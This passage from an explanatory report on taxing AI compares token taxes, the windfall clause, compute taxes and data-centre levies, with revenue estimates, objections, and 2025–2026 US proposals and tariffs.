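Researchers have not yet solved the technical problems in the first two steps, so for now a government would need full access, which companies resist because it exposes their trade secrets. Counting tokens is hard because a developer can split the same text into tokens in several ways, secretly substitute a cheaper model, or misreport hidden reasoning tokens. If the developer owns its data centres, no independent party keeps the log. To find companies that run downloaded models on their own machines, Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced chips, which would need some of the same systems as a chip tax.

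Much of the difficulty with a token tax comes from counting tokens. If the tax were instead a percentage of the bill, a tax office could check invoices, as it does for other sales taxes, but it would collect nothing from free chatbots.

The choice between a percentage and a fixed charge per token also affects the comparison with a tax on arithmetic operations. Irwin and colleagues admit that operations may be easier to audit, but argue that tokens are a steadier measure of the work AI replaces. If a better model writes the same 1,000 tokens with half the operations, a tax on operations falls by half, while a fixed charge per token stays the same. A percentage tax would also fall if competition forced the provider to pass its savings on to customers.

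For anyone who wants to slow AI, the larger problem with a token tax is that it misses training, because developers sell no tokens when they train a model. Faivre and Cen compare it with a tax on purchases of data-centre compute, which reaches both training and use. Suppose a developer rents $1 billion of compute, uses half for research and half to serve customers, and sells $800 million of tokens. A 10% tax on compute raises $100 million, and a 10% token tax without exemptions raises $80 million. If the developer moves half of its customer compute to research and its sales fall by half, the compute tax still raises $100 million, but the token tax raises $40 million.

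A token tax therefore makes serving customers less attractive than research, at least in the short run. Over time it should also reduce training, because developers train models to sell access to them. Faivre and Cen suggest choosing the tax base by where the harm arises, with a tax near the customer for harms that grow with use and one further up the supply chain for harms that are hard to reverse once a model exists.

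### The windfall clause

O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed that AI companies promise to give away part of any historically unprecedented profits for the benefit of humanity. Signing would be voluntary, but the promise would be legally binding. The amount would depend on a company's yearly profit as a share of gross world product, the economic output of the whole world:

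| Profit as a share of gross world product | Share of the profit in this band that the company gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Apple's profit in 2018 was about 0.06% of world output, so the company would have owed nothing under the windfall clause. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a company that makes $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It would owe $488 billion, about a tenth of its profit.

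The threshold is high so that companies can afford to sign. Directors of American companies must act in the company's interest, and courts judge a decision by its expected cost at the time. If the company in the example had a 1% chance of reaching such profits, and would then pay $488 billion every year, the expected cost of the promise in 2019 would be about $650 million, with future payments discounted at 10% a year. For comparison, the largest corporate donor of 2015 gave about $450 million in cash. In return for signing, the company might gain public goodwill, recruit researchers more easily, and face less risk that a government seizes its assets.

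This bargain gets worse for a company as its prospects improve. If the chance of such profits rises from 1% to 20%, the expected cost rises to about $13 billion. The companies most likely to owe money therefore have the most reason not to sign, and O'Keefe and colleagues say this makes the project urgent. They also worry that investors would prefer companies that had not signed, and suggest that signatories could pay in shares instead of cash.

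The clause also raises nothing if large profits are spread across many companies. Ten companies that each earn 0.09% of world output would together earn 0.9% and owe nothing. If competition drives AI prices down, customers keep the gains. A consumption tax would raise revenue from those gains, but the clause would not.

A company could try to avoid the clause by moving profits to a subsidiary, but the clause could count the whole group's profits. Enforcing a contract against one of the richest organisations in the world would be harder. In an earlier conference version of the proposal, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) conceded that taxation might be better overall. They preferred to start with the clause because it requires the consent of individual companies instead of a political majority, and because it could share the money across borders. Korinek and Lockwood recommend windfall clauses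 as preparation for stage 1, since they work like insurance that pays out only if AI transforms the economy.

### How the three compare

According to the Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, a tax on AI that raises substantial revenue can probably do little to slow AI down. For a compute tax, this depends on how much buyers cut back when prices rise. If their total spending stays constant, as in the earlier case, a 100% tax both halves the compute they buy and gives the government half of what they spend. If a 1% rise in price instead cuts purchases by 2%, revenue peaks at a 100% tax rate, and raising the rate further to slow AI more would reduce revenue.

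| | Compute tax | Token tax | Windfall clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Chips, chip-hours or training operations | Tokens, or the price that customers pay for them | Profits above 0.1% of gross world product |
| Payer | Chip buyer, data-centre operator or AI developer | AI provider, which may pass the cost to customers | AI companies that signed |
| Timing of revenue | When companies buy or use chips, even if AI earns no profit | When customers use AI | Only after a signatory's profits become enormous |
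| Reach over training | Direct | Indirect, through lower expected sales | Almost none |
| Effect on the pace of AI | Can slow it, if the rate is high and keeps rising | Slows use a little, and may move compute towards research | Close to none |
| Enforceability | Helped by countable chips and few suppliers, but computing can move abroad | Moving data centres doesn't avoid it, but token counts are hard to check and self-hosted models escape | Binding on signatories only, and hard to enforce against a very powerful company |

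## Revenue proposals, objections and actual levies, 2025 to 2026

The compute tax reached a wider public in the spring of 2026. In a March television interview, the former presidential candidate Andrew Yang said the US should stop taxing labour and tax AI instead (Angelo, *Ex-presidential candidate Andrew Yang says it's time to 'stop taxing labor'*, 2026). He argued that taxes discourage whatever they fall on, so a country worried about jobs shouldn't tax hiring. An AI tax would have to raise a great deal to replace individual income tax, which brought in $2.6 trillion in 2025, more than half of US federal revenue.

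In May, the Wall Street Journal asked economists and investors about a compute tax. Yang wanted the money to go directly to ordinary people and not into the general budget, according to PYMNTS's summary of the article, *A New Idea Is Gaining Ground* (2026). The Nobel laureate Simon Johnson called the tax "a sensible policy lever" for slowing automation, as quoted in Michel's *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*. Korinek told the newspaper that the idea had become much more mainstream in three months, but he expected it to raise only "a little bit of money", as Albrecht notes in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (2026). By June, some progressives were proposing taxes on tokens and on data centres' energy use, according to Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026).

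### How much a compute tax could raise

A rough calculation supports Korinek. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* projects that hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, will spend roughly $700 billion on data centres in 2026. A 10% levy on that would raise at most $70 billion. Paying $1,000 a month to each of the roughly 260 million adults in the US would cost about $3.1 trillion a year. The levy would cover just over 2% of that, or about $22 a month per adult.

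This comparison is rough, but the corrections it needs are small next to a gap of more than fortyfold. The $700 billion may include spending abroad, and it excludes smaller companies. Using Goldman Sachs's figure of $581 billion for capital spending by a few US hyperscalers would lower the yield to $58 billion. Companies would probably deduct the levy from their taxable profits, which would reduce corporate tax revenue. The payments could cost less than $3.1 trillion if they replaced existing benefits or if the government taxed part of them back.

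The $70 billion also assumes that companies buy as much as before. This table starts from the same $700 billion and shows the yearly revenue, with the fall in purchases in brackets, for three assumptions about how strongly buyers respond:

| Tax rate | A 1% price rise cuts purchases by 0.5% | By 1% | By 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $67 billion (5%) | $64 billion (9%) | $58 billion (17%) |
| 100% | $495 billion (29%) | $350 billion (50%) | $175 billion (75%) |
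| 300% | $1,050 billion (50%) | $525 billion (75%) | $131 billion (94%) |

The last column shows the conflict between revenue and delay that Tracy Gordon and Elena Patel of the Tax Policy Center describe. Tripling the rate from 100% to 300% reduces revenue by $44 billion, because a tax that sharply slows AI shrinks its own base. In the other two columns, the higher rate raises more money, but not enough to pay everyone $1,000 a month. Revenue in the middle column can never exceed $700 billion, and in the first column the payments would require a tax of more than 2,000%.

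Gordon and Patel add that a tax on training compute loses revenue as training becomes more efficient. So far, companies have spent more on compute even as algorithms improved, but a government could not count on that continuing.

Gordon and Patel also doubt that any tax on AI alone could fix the US budget. They cite a study by Karen Dynan, Douglas Elmendorf and Louise Sheiner, in which AI lowers projected federal debt in 2056 by 39 to 49 percentage points of GDP. Official projections have the debt rising from 101% of GDP to 175% by then, so even the best case leaves it near 126%. Debt falls most when AI shifts income from workers to owners of capital. If the government taxed those gains at ordinary income rates, debt would end up below its present share of GDP. Gordon and Patel therefore prefer to tax capital income more effectively, whether or not it comes from AI.

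### Objections and replies

The economist Brian Albrecht thinks legislators could not define taxable compute. The same GPU can train a language model or render a video game, and autocorrect on a phone is computing too. Companies would relabel what they do to avoid a narrow definition, while a broad one would tax everything with a processor. Every exemption, such as one for medical AI or climate modelling, would give lobbyists something to fight over.

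The difficulty of defining AI is a better argument against taxing AI work than against taxing AI chips. The US tariff of January 2026 already uses performance and memory bandwidth to target AI accelerators without covering laptops, as Stan (2026) explains in *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*. Officials would have to update such thresholds regularly, because companies can design chips that fall just below them, but they would not need to decide what counts as AI.

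Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, objects that a compute tax would also make drug discovery, weather forecasting and fraud detection more expensive. ITIF adds that higher costs would discourage small firms most. Albrecht connects the objection to production efficiency. The effect on these users depends on the tax rate and compute's share of their budgets. If compute is a tenth of the cost of a drug-discovery project and suppliers pass on the whole tax, a 10% tax raises the project's cost by 1% and a 200% tax raises it by 20%. Restrepo's objection is therefore fairly weak against a low tax meant to raise money and much stronger against one high enough to slow AI.

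Compute can also move abroad. Albrecht expects a US tax to push training runs to Canada, the Gulf states or wherever else power is cheap and taxes are lower. ITIF points out that companies are already looking at Brazil and Mexico, and that the United Arab Emirates has long wanted to become a data-centre hub. If companies leave, the US loses the revenue and the tax does little or nothing to delay AI development. The usual reply is that data centres take years to move. That protects the revenue from existing buildings, but a company choosing a site for its next data centre can respond to the tax immediately.

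Albrecht goes further and suggests that compute might deserve a subsidy. A company that makes or uses more chips may help others learn to make or use them better, and a technology used across the economy lets people invent things that the technology's makers never get paid for. By Pigou's reasoning, the government should subsidise an activity that benefits outsiders. If an hour of chip time causes other people $0.50 of harm and $0.30 of benefit, the right tax is $0.20, and if the figures are reversed, the right subsidy is $0.20.

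Albrecht makes this argument tentatively. He concedes that most of the learning may happen inside Nvidia, which already profits from it, and he generally distrusts arguments from side effects because people can assert whichever ones they like. His argument shows that having no tax is not automatically neutral, but justifying a subsidy would also require an estimate of the harms, including the risk of catastrophe.

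He also argues that a tax on capital ends up hurting workers, because investors put their money elsewhere and wages fall. This argument is convincing where AI makes workers more productive. But where AI competes with workers for the same tasks, making AI more expensive should protect their wages, at least for a while, which is what Johnson wants.

ITIF rejects the worry behind these proposals. It estimates that at most about 8% of jobs are at high risk of automation, and says labour's lost share of income went to housing and self-employment rather than to machines. Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford does see a problem, but would correct the tax advantage that machines already have over workers before adding a tax on computing.

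### A temporary tax to prevent a debt crisis

Peter McCluskey, who writes about investing and AI on the blog Bayesian Investor, replied to Albrecht in July 2026. He agreed that a compute tax is inefficient and would be a bad idea if fears about AI are misplaced. But he was asking what a government should do if it suddenly lost much of its revenue and its other taxes were already close to their limits. In that situation, he cares more about avoiding ruin than maximising output.

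McCluskey's *Safety Net When AIs Take Our Jobs* (Bayesian Investor, 2025) describes a scenario in which half of US workers lose their jobs at once, around 2030, and $5 trillion a year moves from wages to company profits. Under existing rules, the government would lose about $1.7 trillion in tax on wages and recover about $1 trillion from profits, dividends and capital gains. It would need $3 trillion more for the safety net, leaving a gap of $3.7 trillion a year.

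Borrowing might not cover the gap, even in a booming economy. McCluskey assumes growth of 30% a year and interest rates of 31%, because businesses would also be eager to borrow. In his simulation, the budget takes 16 years to return to surplus, and for several of those years the deficit is more than twice the government's revenue. He puts the chance of a debt spiral, in which investors eventually stop lending, above 50%. So he turns to taxes:

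| Tax | Yearly revenue | Main constraint |
|---|---|---|
| 30% value-added tax, after rebates to poorer people | $1.5 trillion | A higher rate would feed a black market |
| Effective corporate tax raised from 18% to 35% | $1.36 trillion | A higher rate would lead to more evasion |
| 2% yearly tax on land value | $0.5 trillion | A higher rate could bankrupt banks that lend against land |
| 200% tax on GPUs and similar hardware, plus $0.20 per kilowatt-hour on business electricity | $1.3 trillion | The government must track hardware very strictly |

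Employers would get back $5,000 per human worker, to offset the electricity tax.

In his reply to Albrecht, McCluskey says he turned to the compute tax only when the other taxes still left a trillion-dollar gap, but the earlier figures don't quite match this. The first three taxes raise $3.36 trillion, about $340 billion short, and the fourth turns that into a surplus of almost $1 trillion. A gap of more than $1 trillion appears if the government also has to rescue the banks, whose old loans would lose much of their value as interest rates rose. McCluskey estimates that a rescue spread over 12 years would cost $1 trillion a year, although he thinks 12 years is far too optimistic.

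The $1.3 trillion estimate may also be too high. If buyers' total spending stays constant, a 200% tax takes two-thirds of it. Even if all $700 billion that hyperscalers spend on data centres in 2026 went to taxed chips, the tax would raise about $470 billion. The remaining $800 billion or more would have to come from electricity or from growth in chip spending before 2030.

McCluskey wants the tax to last only as long as a shock like the Covid pandemic. He expects the world to be so rich a few years later that the cost of an inefficient tax will look minor. Until then, the revenue would help convince voters that the safety net will hold, making them less tempted to seize wealth in other ways. He sees slower adoption of robots as a small bonus because it allows more time for political adjustment. He answers concerns about relocation by arguing that data centres take years to move and that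 some must stay near their users to respond quickly.

A short tax limits relocation, but it gives buyers who expect it to end soon a reason to wait, which would cut revenue exactly when the government needs it. The government would also need its tracking system in place before the crisis, and McCluskey says enforcement would be almost as drastic as the measures needed to stop AI progress altogether. His case for drafting legislation now is stronger than his revenue estimate, because little is lost if the shock never comes and the draft goes unused.

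### Levies on AI chips

None of the US levies on AI chips is meant to slow AI or compensate people for lost jobs. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from certain AI chips sold to China. The administration had banned those sales in April and announced in July that it would allow them. It issued the export licences two days after Nvidia's chief executive agreed to the payment, according to the Tax Policy Center. President Trump said he had first asked for 20%.

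A Wall Street research firm estimated that the deal would bring in about $2 billion, which implies sales of roughly $13 billion. The government was charging for permission to sell, and the deal let more compute reach China than the ban would have. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may be why neither the companies nor the administration called the payment a tax.

The January 2026 chip tariff looks much more like a compute tax. It charges 25% on a narrow range of advanced chips, but Stan lists seven exceptions, including one for chips that go into US data centres. Hsiao (2026) reports in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* that, because of this exception, importers paid almost no tariff on the $143.2 billion of computer processing units they brought in during the first half of 2026. A 25% charge on all of those units would have raised about $36 billion,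 roughly what a 10% levy on $700 billion a year would raise in six months. Even without the exception, the tariff would have raised less than that, because it doesn't cover all of the units.

The exception applies only to data centres above 100 megawatts, according to CCIA's *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers, Under Section 232* (2026). The largest AI sites are therefore exempt, while smaller ones may have to pay. A government trying to slow the most advanced AI would tax the largest sites and exempt the smaller ones.

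The tariff is meant to bring chip manufacturing to the US. In September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the administration was preparing a wider chip tariff that would exempt companies producing in the US (The Korea Times, *Lutnick*, 2026). A review that could end the data-centre exception was due on 1 July. On 23 October the exception was still under review, and CCIA warned that a separate trade investigation could also lead to tariffs on data-centre equipment.

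CCIA, a technology trade association, estimates that a 25% tariff on chips and servers would make data centres 15.6% more expensive to build. It says this would put about $900 billion of investment planned for 2027 to 2031 at risk. CCIA has an interest in a high estimate, but the 15.6% figure can still be used to estimate the delay a tariff would cause. If total spending stays constant and the cost of compute rises by 15.6%, the earlier delay formula gives only about five weeks when effective compute quadruples every year, and about eleven weeks when it doubles.

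### Taxes on data centres

In August 2026, Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, proposed an excise tax on US data centres. Operators would pay a low single-digit percentage of their gross receipts (revenue before costs). Wyden's staff wanted to raise money for communities and for workers affected by AI, and said the tax would not end data-centre development. The tax would exempt internet infrastructure, small local operators and small corporate IT departments. It would also exempt the share of a data centre's assets that dates from before 2024, except for the largest companies.

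The staff paper proposes a way to tax companies that run AI on their own hardware and so never sell compute. For the largest operators and customers, the tax office would calculate minimum receipts from the cost of equipment, rent, wages and electricity, plus a profit margin. The company would pay tax on this amount or its actual receipts, whichever was larger. This would address much of the problem that Faivre and Cen found in taxes on receipts, but it would lead to arguments about costs and margins. The paper leaves open how to treat data centres abroad, although it would tax those in space.

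Adam Michel of the libertarian Cato Institute objects that a tax on receipts is owed whether or not a company can afford it. His example in *Senator Wyden's AI Tax Could Push Data Center Tax Rates Above 100 Percent* (Michel 2026) is a model data centre that cost $1 billion and makes a profit of $33 million on revenue of $220 million. A 3% tax on revenue would be $6.6 million, or 20% of the profit. In Santa Clara County, California, where other taxes already take 80% of the profit, it would take the rest. In Charlotte, North Carolina, it would raise the total tax from 24% to 44% of the profit.

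These calculations hold revenue fixed. An operator that could raise its prices by about 3.1% would keep the same profit, and its customers would pay the tax instead. Michel's other point is harder to answer. Wyden wants the largest companies to pay, but if they are also the most profitable, the tax takes a smaller share of their profit than of their weaker competitors' profit.

Based on Michel's model, the tax might raise little at first. If $700 billion of new data centres earned revenue at the same rate, a 3% tax on that revenue would bring in about $4.6 billion a year. The tax would raise more as companies built more, and AI data centres may earn more per dollar invested. By comparison, a 10% levy on construction spending would raise $70 billion in one year.

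In *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*, Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson of the Tax Foundation criticise Wyden for leaving terms such as "internet infrastructure" undefined. They also examine a July bill from Senator Mark Warner which, like Wyden's proposal, would stop many AI data centres from deducting the full cost of equipment in the first year. They estimate that Warner's bill would raise $29.9 billion over ten years, or $18.2 billion after accounting for slower growth. Most of that revenue is tax that companies would otherwise have paid later, so the yearly gain becomes a loss by 2034.

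Lautz and colleagues warn that such taxes could drive investment abroad. But they estimate that Warner's bill would shrink the economy by less than 0.05% in the long run, so the danger looks small for that bill. They give no comparable estimate for Wyden's excise.

Wyden released draft legislative text on 23 October, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security, Fair Contributions* (2026). He presented it alongside a bill to expand unemployment insurance and support the incomes of workers who retrain after losing their jobs to AI. That is probably the closest Congress has come to Yang's idea, although the money would go to people who need help rather than to every adult.

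Virginia's 2026 budget deal included a smaller levy, a temporary tax of 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour on data centres' electricity, with revenue capped at $600 million a year for two years, according to Particle News' *Virginia Democrats Strike Deal to Temporarily Tax Data Center Power*. For a chip that draws one kilowatt, the tax is about a cent an hour. The state also kept sales-tax exemptions for data centres worth nearly $2 billion a year, which is more than the new tax can raise. TaxProf Blog's *Virginia Rewrites Its AI Data Center Tax Bargain* (2026) defends the combination because it leaves investment untaxed and charges data centres for costs that their operation may impose on others.

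On 20 November, Trump threatened "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres in other countries. He said China would otherwise take all of them and the jobs should stay in the US, as Mollman (2026) reports in *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*. He gave no rate or starting date, and said he had not yet told his own officials about it. Republicans had just done badly in midterm elections in which many voters showed hostility to data-centre construction, according to Rainey (2026) in *Trump Defends Data Centers, Threatens to Tax Companies That Build Them Outside the US*.

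Taxing American companies' overseas data centres as well as domestic ones could make it harder for those companies to avoid paying by moving abroad, although foreign companies could still build there. But Trump wants more data centres in the US, and taxing only the overseas ones would encourage companies to build at home.
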